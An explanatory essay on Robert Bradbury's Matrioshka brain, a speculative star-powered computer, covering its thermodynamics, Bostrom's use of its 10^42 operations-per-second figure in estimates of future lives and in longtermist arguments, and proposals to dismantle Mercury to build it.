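# Robert Bradbury's Matrioshka brain and its influence on ideas of the far future

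## Bradbury's design for a computer powered by a whole star

A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and runs on its entire output of light. Its machinery forms nested shells, like the Russian dolls it is named after, and each shell runs on waste heat from the one inside it. Robert Bradbury (1956–2011), a futurist and a campaigner for longer human life, coined the name in 1999 and described the design in a manuscript that he never formally published. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a performance figure from the design to estimate how many lives the future could hold, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg drew on Bradbury's analysis of how to take planets apart, and the novelist Charles Stross based *Accelerando* on the design.

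Bradbury thought about civilisations far older than ours mainly because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no alien civilisations even though the universe seems to offer many chances for them. In *Remembering Robert Bradbury*, Dvorsky (2011) recalled him as a "voracious collector" of papers on the paradox who insisted that humanity would learn about its own future from the right answer. Bradbury's other main subject was death. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, he told a conference audience that people could live for 2,000 years once medicine had eliminated all disease, and he advised those over forty to look into cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

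### From the Jupiter brain to the Matrioshka brain

The manuscript, *Matrioshka Brains*, is dated 21 July 1999 and grew out of a discussion of "Jupiter brains" from about November 1997. Bradbury kept revising it until 2004. He warned in the text that it had not been peer reviewed, which matters when later authors use its figures.

A Jupiter brain is a single computer the size of a planet. The idea circulated in the 1990s on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to escape the limits of human biology. Members disagreed about who thought of it first. Bradbury (2004), in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, named Perry Metzger as the probable source. Sandberg (1999), in *Meme trace*, pointed to Keith Henson, who had talked of turning Jupiter's mass into computers to run copies of himself. Sandberg also pointed to an earlier source, the novelist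 Olaf Stapledon, who had imagined a planet-sized mind.

Anders Sandberg, then another regular on the list, worked on the limits of such machines at the same time as Bradbury. "The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects: Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains" reviewed what physics permits in density, speed, size, heat and communication. Hanson (1999), in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, announced the paper on 28 December, five months after the first date on Bradbury's manuscript, so the two men probably influenced each other through conversation and drafts as much as through print. One of Sandberg's worked examples, Zeus, is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of diamond-like material. He found that the links between its processors would fill more than 99.9 per cent of the volume, even if only one link in a hundred was long-distance.

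In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message of 6 July, Bradbury (1999) called Jupiter brains "an obsolete concept" and gave two reasons. A body the size of Jupiter could not use all the power of a star without melting, and if it were solid it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through itself. The first reason is easy to check, because a surface the size of Jupiter's would have to be at about 18,000 K to radiate the Sun's whole output, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

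Sandberg later came to much the same view of the heat problem. A ball of processors makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so beyond a certain size it overheats. In a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he put the largest radius at 3σT⁴/P, where P is the heat produced per cubic metre, T is the highest temperature the material can stand and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Even at 3,600 K, which he gives as the melting point of molecular matter, a ball that gives off 100 watts per cubic centimetre can be no more than 29 centimetres in radius. At the power density of a human brain, the limit is 2 kilometres. Pumped coolant raises these limits but takes up volume and adds delay. Sandberg concluded that a planet-sized machine would have to compute reversibly (discussed below) or consist mostly of passive storage.

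### How the shells work

Bradbury's answer was to spread the computer out. He built on an idea that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960, based on an argument about growth that Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* explains step by step. A civilisation that grows by 1 per cent a year grows a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. That would exhaust any planet, and the obvious next source of energy is the star. A structure that captures most of a star's light is now called a Dyson sphere. Dyson imagined it as a place to live, whereas Bradbury wanted to use the captured light for computing.

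Bradbury took the hardware from Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, which described machines assembled atom by atom. They included the rod-logic computer, in which molecular rods slide and block one another to carry out logical steps. Bradbury and his circle used the word computronium for matter rearranged to compute as much as possible, and rod logic was their best-studied candidate. The heat it would produce pushed Bradbury towards a dispersed design. *Reversible computing & MBrains* (Bradbury, 1999) quotes Drexler's estimate that rod logic at full speed would produce about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, more than any cooling system could remove. Even a one-centimetre cube needs coolant moving at close to the speed of sound.

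Each unit of a Matrioshka brain has a collector, a computer and a radiator. In the innermost shell, the collectors face the star and turn its light into power. The computers run on this power and turn it into heat. A fluid carries the heat to radiators on the side away from the star, which shed it outward as infrared light. The collectors of the next shell catch that light, and the process repeats at a lower temperature. In Bradbury's design, the outermost shell radiates at or slightly above 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space.

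Different temperatures suit different materials, and Bradbury counted this as one of the design's strengths. He listed titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond, silicon carbide, gallium arsenide, silicon, organic compounds and high-temperature superconductors, each with its own limit on operating temperature. A solar system contains only so much of each element, so a brain that uses many materials can turn more of the available matter into computers. He did not assume that rod logic would be best everywhere. Each shell would orbit as close to the star as its material could withstand, to shorten the distance signals travel. Heat near the star remains the difficulty, and *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025), a study of how humanity might come to use a star's whole output, names the stability of materials at extreme temperatures as the main obstacle to a Matrioshka brain.

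The design in the manuscript uses about 4 × 10^26 watts, the Sun's luminosity, and about 10^21 kilograms of thin collectors, roughly the mass of the largest asteroid, Ceres. The collector mass is plausible. Spread over a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, it comes to 3.6 grams per square metre, and Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, puts present-day solar-sail membranes at 1 to 10 grams per square metre. Film of that weight would also stay in orbit, because Garrett calculates that sunlight blows a sheet out of the system only if it weighs less than about 1.5 grams per square metre.

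The collectors would need less material than the cooling system. The heat a surface can radiate is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the temperature of a shell multiplies the area it needs by sixteen. Bradbury knew this and expected the computers in each unit to weigh very little compared with their radiators and cooling fluid. He admitted that this part of the design still needed working out.

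Signals also take longer to cross a larger machine. In *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) estimate the signal delay in a mind around a Sun-like star at about ten minutes, and suggest that delay may matter more than power in deciding whether the machine is one mind or a loose federation of many. To reduce delays, Bradbury proposed that the shells communicate mostly inward, where the paths are shorter. He also conceded that a smaller machine might finish some problems sooner, and recommended the Matrioshka brain for the largest ones.

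The same authors treat solid shells as impossible, since a rigid sphere around a star is unstable. Their "shells" consist of many separate orbiting units, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm. Bradbury also described his layers as made of nodes in orbit. Without constant steering, the members of a swarm would start to collide, perhaps within a few orbits.

### Does the nesting help?

Bradbury argued for several shells on the grounds that a single shell wastes power. In July 1999 he wrote that a single layer of computronium might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy, and a nested brain 80 to 90 per cent. If an outer shell runs on the heat that an inner shell gives off, it seems to add computing without needing any extra power.

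The astronomer Jason Wright (2023) tested the idea in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* and found little or no advantage in it for computation. His argument starts from the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which is the least heat a computer can release when it erases one bit of memory. Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, and the lost entropy, or disorder, must leave as heat. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A computer that erases bits is therefore limited by how much entropy it can get rid of.

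For a machine around a star, that amount follows from two temperatures. Light from a hot source carries little entropy per joule, and light from a cool radiator carries a lot. All the energy that comes in must go out again, so the room for computing is the difference between the entropy that leaves with the outgoing infrared and the entropy that arrived with the starlight. Wright's formula for the greatest number of erasures per second is

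r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/Tₛ)

where L is the star's luminosity, T the temperature of the shell and Tₛ that of the star's surface. The factor 4/3 is there because radiation carries slightly more entropy than the same heat would in a solid. For the Sun, L is 3.8 × 10^26 watts and Tₛ is 5,772 K. With a shell at 300 K, L/(kT ln 2) comes to 1.33 × 10^47, the 4/3 raises it to 1.78 × 10^47, and the last bracket, 0.95, brings it down to about 1.7 × 10^47 erasures per second.

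A second shell at 1,000 K, placed inside the first, could erase at most 4.4 × 10^46 bits per second. The outer shell would then receive light from a source at 1,000 K instead of 5,772 K, and because this light already carries the entropy added by the inner shell, the outer shell could erase at most 1.24 × 10^47 bits per second. Together they could erase 1.7 × 10^47, exactly as many as the outer shell could alone. The inner shell's temperature cancels out of the sum, and the same would happen with any number of inner shells. Since every shell needs its own collectors, steering and upkeep, Wright concluded that the best arrangement has only the outer one.

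That calculation assumes perfect machinery and uses optical devices called circulators to stop shells from radiating back towards the star. Bradbury might have replied that nesting is meant for imperfect machinery. Wright also checked that case, using a standard formula for engines that run at a finite speed, and found that inner shells reduce the amount of computation. In the example above, the single shell drops to about 1.4 × 10^47 erasures per second and the pair to about 1.1 × 10^47, because each conversion from light to power creates entropy, which leaves less room for the entropy from the computers. The 30 per cent figure cannot be a physical limit, because an ideal single shell at 300 K turns about 95 per cent of sunlight into usable work.

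There is an important exception for Bradbury's design if the computers use far more energy per step than Landauer's limit requires, and the energy per step does not fall as they get colder. The amount of computation then depends on the total work extracted, and the same energy can do work several times as it passes from hot shells to cold ones. Wright's five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, extract a total of 3.56 times the star's luminosity as work, and an infinite number of shells between the same temperatures would extract about 5.4 times.

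Bradbury's numbers seem to fall in this range. Dividing the Sun's output by the 10^42 operations per second that Bostrom borrowed gives 4 × 10^-16 joules per operation, more than 100,000 times the Landauer minimum for one erasure at 300 K. Some of that gap comes from how operations are counted, since one "operation" may involve many erasures. Still, Wright's verdict applies most clearly to a perfected machine, and for the cruder one that Bradbury could calculate in 1999, nesting might give a gain of somewhat less than four times. Most of that gain would require much larger outer shells. The two inner shells supply 1.5 of the 3.56, and the 10 K shell, which adds less than 0.7, has 810,000 times the area of the one at 300 K.

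Reversible computing would loosen the limit but would not restore the case for the shells. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it need not erase bits as it goes. Bradbury knew the work on it and noted that it requires more complicated circuits and time spent undoing calculations. In December 1999 Wei Dai, another member of the list, used reversible computing to argue for a quite different design, a single supercooled sphere that never erases anything itself and sends its unwanted bits to the edge of the civilisation or to black holes. Bradbury found the black holes interesting but rejected the sphere, arguing that cooling below 2.7 K takes too much energy and that cold machines need huge radiators. Wright answers more generally that even a reversible computer makes errors, and that correcting them produces entropy. The ceiling of 10^47 applies to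 erasures, so a reversible machine might perform many more operations than that, but it would still have to send its entropy out through the same outer surface.

### Hot and small, or cold and large

If one shell is enough, the remaining choice is its temperature. Wright's formulas give the following for a single complete shell around the Sun.

| Temperature | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Time for light to cross | Area, compared with 300 K | Most erasures per second |
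|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 2.6 minutes | 0.008 | 4.4 × 10^46 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 29 minutes | 1 | 1.7 × 10^47 |
| 100 K | 15 | 4.3 hours | 81 | 5.2 × 10^47 |
| 30 K | 172 | 48 hours | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10^48 |

Lowering the operating temperature from 300 K to 30 K multiplies the computing rate by ten and the area, and presumably the mass, by ten thousand. For a large shell, the rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass increases the rate by about 20 per cent. Wright inferred that builders will make their machines small and hot if obtaining material takes any effort at all. If they have too little material to surround the star, they should put it as near the star as it can go without melting. Bradbury had allowed for this in the manuscript, where he remarked that small, hot brains might be better than large, cold ones. In 2026, Curtis and colleagues, including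 Wright, again argued for compact, hot machines.

Garrett replied directly in a paper from August 2026. He accepts Wright's scalings but disputes which resource will run short. A hot machine does more computing per kilogram, while a cold one does more per joule, about thirty times more at 10 K than at 300 K. A civilisation that expects to last for a very long time needs to gather its material only once but needs energy continuously, so Garrett expects it to build cold machines. He also thinks it could obtain enough material. At 12 K and 5 grams per square metre, a swarm that used a few ten-millionths of the Sun's output would weigh about a fifth as much as Ceres. Using all of the Sun's output would take 8 × 10^26 kilograms, which is 0.4 of Jupiter's mass and nearly a million times the mass of Bradbury's collectors.

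Garrett grants that nobody can know in advance whether mass or energy would limit a real civilisation. His argument concerns total output, not speed. Around the Sun, his 12 K panels would orbit at about 540 times the Earth's distance, and a signal would take six days to cross the swarm. The swarm is a single thin population of panels, without the inner shells, and each panel collects its own starlight and radiates at the temperature of its surroundings.

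## Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost while stars go unused

Until somebody builds such a machine, nearly all of every star's light escapes into empty space. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" estimates how many people could be living on that energy, and treats every year before humanity settles other stars as a loss of their lives. One of the three numbers in his main estimate comes from Bradbury's manuscript.

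Bostrom started from an earlier estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002). Ćirković used the rate at which entropy increases to estimate that our region of the universe loses at least 10^46 potential lives per century. Bostrom wanted a cautious lower bound, but this estimate assumed that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, which no known technology comes close to doing. He instead multiplied the number of stars by the computing power that published designs could draw from each, then divided by the computing power that one human mind needs. The people in his estimate are therefore simulated, and Bostrom assumed that a computer running the right program would be conscious.

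His region was the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, and he gave it 10^13 stars. For each star he took 10^42 operations per second from Bradbury, and for each brain 10^17 operations per second or less. The sum is

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

minds running at once. If each lives for a hundred years, a century of delay costs 10^38 lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss per second is 3 × 10^28, which Bostrom rounded to 10^29.

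Bostrom added a biological estimate for readers who doubt that computers could hold people. If 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and over 10^13 lives would be lost with each second of delay. This estimate does not depend on Bradbury's ideas. It is 10^15 times lower than the estimate for computers, because Bostrom assumes that a computer around a star holds 10^25 minds, while a biological settlement holds 10^10 people.

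### Where 10^42 comes from

The figure follows almost directly from Drexler's rod-logic computer and the Sun's power output. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, puts the speed of Drexler's machine, which is the size of a sugar cube, at 10^21 instructions per second. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, put the power consumption of a one-centimetre cube at 10^5 watts, some tens of per cent of which would go on pumping coolant. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, enough for 3.8 × 10^21 cubes, which together would perform 3.8 × 10^42 operations per second. This calculation is a reconstruction, but its result is within a factor of four of the published figure, which leaves some room for losses.

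A claim Bradbury made in July 1999 allows a second check. He wrote that a Matrioshka brain would have between 1,000 trillion and 10,000 trillion times the thought capacity of the whole human population. With six billion people alive, that is equivalent to between 6 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 human minds. Dividing 10^42 operations per second by those numbers gives roughly 10^16 to 10^17 for each mind, close to what Bostrom assumed. So Bradbury was already describing some 10^25 minds per star four years before "Astronomical Waste", although Bostrom could have reached that figure by simple division.

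Denser hardware would not necessarily raise the total. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives mechanical nanocomputers about 10^28 operations per second per cubic metre, or 10^22 for a sugar cube, ten times the figure Bostrom quotes. But a star supplies a fixed amount of power, so the total depends on the energy used per operation, which is 10^-16 joules in the reconstruction. A cube that worked ten times faster by drawing ten times the power would not change the star's total.

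Other assumptions about the hardware give much lower or higher figures. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Matrioshka Brain*, a short paper from the University of Leicester, that the structure would have 9 × 10^18 times the power of China's Sunway TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer. TaihuLight could perform about 1.25 × 10^17 operations per second, which puts the brain at about 10^36, a millionth of Bradbury's figure. It drew about 15 megawatts, so running copies of it on a little over a third of the Sun's output would give the same result. The thermodynamic limit for a shell at 300 K is much higher, at about 10^47 bit erasures per second. Bradbury's 10^42 lies roughly in the middle of this range, and it depends on a mechanical computer that nobody had built. He described the manuscript to a reader as "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation.

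### A planet's mass or a planet's size?

Bostrom had already used the figure in 2001, in the preprint on simulations. He argued there that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation at our stage survives to technological maturity, almost none that reach maturity run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. To show that a mature civilisation could run the simulations, he attributed 10^42 operations per second to a computer "with a mass on order of large planet". He credited "Bradbury 2000", though the reference list dates the manuscript to 1999.

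Bradbury meant a machine powered by a star. In a March 2001 message, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Bradbury (2001) wrote of the 10^42 operations "available in an MBrain", his abbreviation for the Matrioshka brain. Bostrom's wording is consistent with this, since a swarm around a star might well weigh as much as a planet. But his later phrase in the preprint, "a single planetary-mass computer", sounds like the Jupiter brain that Bradbury had declared obsolete.

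"Astronomical Waste" brought the star back but described the computer as a "planet-sized" structure associated with it. That cannot literally be right, because a machine of that size would overheat. The error doesn't affect the estimate, which depends only on the star's power, but readers who know the design through Bostrom don't learn what it actually is. George Dvorsky, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), repeated the version with the large planet and left out the star.

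Much larger errors than this one would matter little to the simulation argument. Bostrom estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^32 to 10^35 operations, which the computer would finish in less than a ten-millionth of a second. His range looks low. A hundred billion people living fifty years each would have 1.6 × 10^20 seconds of experience in total, and at his own 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, simulating it would take between 10^34 and 10^37 operations. The computer would then need up to 16 millionths of a second. Even the Leicester machine, at 10^36 operations per second, would finish in about 16 seconds. Bostrom wrote that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much to his argument, and on this point he is right. The revised version that Bostrom (2003) published in *Philosophical Quarterly* made it one of the best-known arguments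 in recent philosophy.

### How much computing is a person?

Estimates of the computing power that a mind needs vary more widely than estimates of what a star can supply. Bostrom based his range on two methods. The roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function is well understood, and got 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. Bostrom had counted synapses and how often they fire, and got 10^16 to 10^17. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith drew on more than 30 experts and four methods, and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain at its tasks. That would give a hundred times as many minds per star as Bostrom had estimated. However, a computer might match the brain at its tasks without having its experiences, and Bostrom's estimate depends on the minds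 having those experiences.

A simulation that has to copy the brain's physics in fine detail needs far more computing power. Bradbury quoted a figure, which he attributed to the neuroscientist Gwen Jacobs, that came to about 3 × 10^30 operations per second for one brain in real time. At that rate a Matrioshka brain could run about 300 billion people, some fifty times the world's population in 2001 but 3 × 10^13 times fewer than Bostrom's 10^25. In a correction later the same day, Bradbury said he did not know where the figure came from and that his own earlier attempt had suggested a Matrioshka brain could not simulate even one person.

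He did not expect anyone to do it that way. He usually put the number of "human mind equivalents" in our solar system at a trillion trillion, and most of these would be programs that do what a brain does more efficiently. Bostrom argued similarly in the preprint that much of the brain's fine detail probably compensates for noisy, unreliable parts, and that better hardware could leave it out. Both men may be right, but then the number of lives can't be calculated from facts about stars alone, because it also depends on how much of a brain one can discard and still have a person.

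### The cosmic endowment

Bostrom returned to the estimate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he discussed the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The endowment is limited because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. He considered probes travelling at up to 99 per cent of the speed of light, which could reach about 10^20 stars.

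Bostrom also raised his estimate of how much computing each star could power. Assuming computers that work close to the Landauer limit, he estimated that sunlight could power about 10^47 operations per second, which is 100,000 times his earlier figure and about as many as Wright's formula allows. The main text of the passage credits Freeman Dyson with the structure and does not mention Bradbury.

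| | "Astronomical Waste" (2003) | *Superintelligence* (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^20 |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^47 |
| Operations per second per mind | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Minds at once | 10^38 | 10^49 |

A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so the endowment comes to 10^85 operations. Simulating a hundred-year life takes about 10^27 operations, so the endowment is enough for 10^58 lives. Bostrom presented this too as a lower bound, because reversible computing, colder computers or other energy sources could raise it. Most of the increase since 2003 comes from the larger region of space, and the change of hardware accounts for five of the eleven extra orders of magnitude. The estimate without digital minds also grew, to about 10^43 lives, once Bostrom allowed people to live in rotating space habitats as well as on planets.

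### Safety before speed

Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total of well-being, should put lowering existential risk ahead of speed, despite the huge losses from every second of delay. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Cutting it by one percentage point, he argued, would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

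The reason is easy to see in symbols. Suppose that a settled cosmos would hold N lives per year for T years, and that humanity has a probability p of getting there. A delay of d years costs p × N × d lives on average. Raising p by a small amount Δp gains Δp × N × T. The two are equal when

d = Δp × T / p

and N has dropped out. With T at a billion years, Δp at 0.01 and p no greater than 1, d is at least 10 million years. Bradbury's 10^42 is part of N, so it has no effect on the ranking. Neither does the cost of a brain, or the choice between digital and biological people. The ranking needs only a future that lasts very much longer than any delay we could cause.

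An estimate based on the expansion of the universe gives a similar answer. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the loss from each year of delay at about one part in five billion of the galaxies we could still reach. By that measure, one percentage point of risk is equivalent to about 50 million years of delay.

The ranking is less secure for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but lives that never begin are no loss to anyone. Bostrom estimated that extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people, a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. But he thought there was some chance that people now alive would live to see ageing cured and enjoy the riches of space. If so, they could lose a great deal from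 delay as well as extinction, because many of them die every day. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has much more reason to want speed.

Bostrom examined this case at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which is about when to build AI far more capable than people. Counting only those alive today, he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full. The number of minds that a star could support does not affect that calculation, and the long view of 2003 and the person-affecting view of 2026 can lead to very different amounts of caution.

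### Against present causes

The size of N does matter when someone must choose between helping people in the far future and helping people today. This comparison is central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make the comparison in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), using Toby Newberry's work on the size of the future. They consider possibilities of up to 10^45 lives, for digital minds across the Milky Way, but use only 10^24 as their main estimate. They suppose that spending a billion dollars on the risks from AI would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. At 10^24 lives, every hundred dollars would then save a trillion lives on average.

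Their argument would still hold if far fewer people were to live in the future. A good charity saves a life for about 4,000 dollars, so a billion dollars saves 250,000 people now. If the same money reduced the risk by one in 100,000, it would save as many lives on average with only 25 billion people in the future, about three times the present population of the Earth. If it bought a reduction of only one in a trillion, the future would need 2.5 × 10^17 lives. Ten billion people per century on Earth for a billion years would make 10^17, which is too few. Settling other stars would provide enough lives, and so would a single Matrioshka brain, which would hold 10^25 minds at a time.

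Bradbury's figure matters most to people who doubt that anyone will ever leave the solar system. By Bostrom's numbers, one star with a Matrioshka brain would hold a hundred times as many people as the whole supercluster would hold in biological form. People who expect humanity to settle galaxies don't need the figure, because the future they expect is already large enough.

David Thorstad, a philosopher and persistent critic of these calculations, disputes a different part of the calculation. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he uses a simple model in which each century has the same value v and the same risk r of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which falls as the risk rises. If r is one in six, which is Ord's estimate of existential risk for the coming century, the future is worth only five centuries. Lowering this century's risk by a fraction f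 adds exactly f × v, so even eliminating it gains no more than the value of one century.

Even if the population grows, Bostrom's large numbers do not hold if the risk stays high. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving 48,000 years is about 10^-38, which cancels Bostrom's 10^38. The Virgo Supercluster is about a hundred million light-years across, and settling much of it would take tens of millions of years even at close to the speed of light. To have a fair chance of lasting that long, a civilisation would need a risk below about one in 100,000 per century.

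Longtermists usually reply that we live in a "time of perils". Ord, for instance, thinks that the danger is unusually high now because our power has outgrown our wisdom, and that it will fall if we survive this period. Once people live around many stars, a single disaster is also less likely to reach them all. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall by several orders of magnitude and then stay low almost indefinitely, and that the reasons given do not support so strong a claim. But his opponents do not need to be sure that the risk will fall this way, because even a one in a hundred chance of it would leave an expected 10^36 lives, a hundredth of 10^38.

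The same reply works against doubts about 10^42, which should make one uneasy about the reply. A reader may give Bradbury's hardware only one chance in a million of working, and the expected loss is still 10^32 lives per century. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), found that the case for longtermism looks strong for people who maximise expected value, but that it may rest on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Many people, including some longtermists, are reluctant to act on such small probabilities. For them it matters whether 10^42 is a sober engineering estimate or a long shot, and the evidence for it is a reasonable calculation based on an untested design.

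All these estimates also assume that the extra lives would be good. Some utilitarians who accept the arithmetic fear that computing on this scale would create suffering on the same scale, and they would prefer that nobody settled the supercluster. The minds need not be human. A fruit fly has about a millionth as many neurons as a person, so if the computing power a mind needs is proportional to its number of neurons, one Matrioshka brain could run 10^31 simulated flies. Anyone who thinks that flies can suffer would have to count them too, and for those who fear such suffering, more minds per star would make the prospect worse.

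## Taking Mercury apart, and whether civilisations would then expand

Bostrom's totals depend on the assumptions that a civilisation can surround a star with machinery and that it will then do the same at other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined both in *Eternity in six hours*. They calculated that humanity could begin settling every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output, collected by a Dyson swarm made from Mercury. They described their section on dismantling the planet as "inspired by Robert Bradbury's unpublished analysis of planetary disassembly".

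In July 1999 Bradbury offered members of the Extropians list a rough draft on the subject and a program that simulated the process. He wanted to start with Mercury because it gets strong sunlight and because collectors made there need little extra speed to reach useful orbits. In April 2000 another member, Greg Burch, asked him to spare Mercury and Venus until people had a chance to examine them. Bradbury (2000), in *SPACE*, replied that "Mercury has got to go".

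### Eleven days or thirty-one years

Both plans rely on a feedback loop. Solar collectors power machines that throw rock into space, the rock is made into more collectors, and these beam their power back to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of panels on the surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that half the planet can be made into collectors. Turning a load of rock into collectors in the right orbits takes five years.

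A rough calculation, starting from one square kilometre of collectors, shows how fast the loop grows. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, that area receives about 9 × 10^9 watts, which leaves 3 × 10^8 watts for lifting material. A kilogram needs 9 million joules to escape from Mercury, so this power lifts about 5 × 10^9 kilograms in five years. Half of that is usable, and at the 3.9 kilograms per square metre that Armstrong and Sandberg allow, it makes 670 square kilometres of new collectors. A full swarm needs 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres, which takes about six rounds of 670-fold growth, or thirty years. Armstrong and Sandberg's model gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

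Energy is scarce only at the beginning. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which a complete swarm with the same losses could supply in under two days. The project's speed depends mainly on the five-year processing time. By the same rough method, cutting that time to one year shortens the project from thirty years to about eight, while a tenfold cut in lifting power lengthens it only to about 45, because the collectors still multiply 67 times in each round.

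Bradbury assumed almost no delay and estimated that taking Mercury apart would take about 11 days. In a message that another list member quoted (Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*), he allowed 12 years for everything else except the two largest planets, 60 years for Saturn and 600 for Jupiter. Bradbury (1999), in *SPACE*, explained that mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers, would cover the whole surface of Mercury, and that the machinery would have to copy itself as fast as nanotechnology might allow. He expected the speed to be limited by how thin the collectors could be and how long they would take to reach the far side of the Sun. That travel time seems to rule out 11 days, because even in a straight line a collector would have to average more than 120 kilometres per second to get there in time, nearly thirty times Mercury's escape velocity.

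In a later blog post, *What is the natural timescale for making a Dyson shell?*, Sandberg set out how quickly or slowly a shell could be built. He credited Bradbury with the lower bound, the time a star needs to give off enough energy to pull the planet apart, which is days for a rocky planet. In his own model, where only energy limits growth, turning the Earth into a shell takes 78 days. But he estimated that moving material across the Earth–Sun distance would take about a year, and explained that his estimate with Armstrong came out in decades because they had assumed slow transport. Construction time also depends on how fast the machines copy themselves, which varies greatly. Extrapolating from living things and existing designs, Sandberg estimated that 100-tonne copiers, each needing 5.6 years to make another, would finish a light shell in 378 years.

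### Would Mercury melt?

Leitl spotted a different problem within a day. He was willing to accept Bradbury's assumptions about nanotechnology, but he asked how much power a planet's surface could take. He called this limit "a very stringent constraint" and complained that he had seen no calculations. Bradbury had already mentioned that the power might at some point exceed any possible cooling.

The blog essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a reply to Armstrong and Sandberg, contains the fullest version of the objection. If the Sun's whole output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to be at 97,000 K to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant solid known melts at around 4,000 K. At 4,000 K, Mercury could radiate about 10^21 watts. If the same amount of power went into lifting material off the planet, taking it apart would take about 50 years. At 1,000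 K, it would take 13,000 years.

A fairer test uses Armstrong and Sandberg's own schedule, which doesn't require sending the Sun's whole output to Mercury. If the lifting is spread evenly over the last four years, the machines on Mercury draw about 1.4 × 10^23 watts and use a tenth of it for lifting. If the rest becomes heat, the surface has to be at about 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice as hot as the Sun's surface, so the plan fails as written. It would be even less workable at Bradbury's faster pace, where machines working at 2,000 K could waste only about one part in 28,000 of the power they put into lifting.

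Bradbury (1999), in *Planetary Dismantlement*, offered Leitl several ways to deal with the waste heat. He hoped that receivers tuned to a single colour of laser light would convert 70 to 90 per cent of the beam, which is far too little for dismantling at that speed. He also suggested letting the planet absorb the heat, but by the essay's calculation, full solar power would warm all of Mercury by more than a degree every second. Radiators on tall diamond stalks are more promising. Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule would require radiators at 2,000 K with about 1,900 times Mercury's surface area. At a kilogram per square metre, these would weigh less than a millionth of the planet, though carrying the heat up to them would be the hard part.

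Bradbury's last resort was to boil Mercury and let the vapour condense on surfaces far away. Sandberg, who agreed in his blog post that the heating would be "major", called this "a pretty good lifting method". Leitl had asked how anyone would trap the vapour, and Bradbury admitted that moving the material from around Mercury to around the Sun would be "an orbital nightmare".

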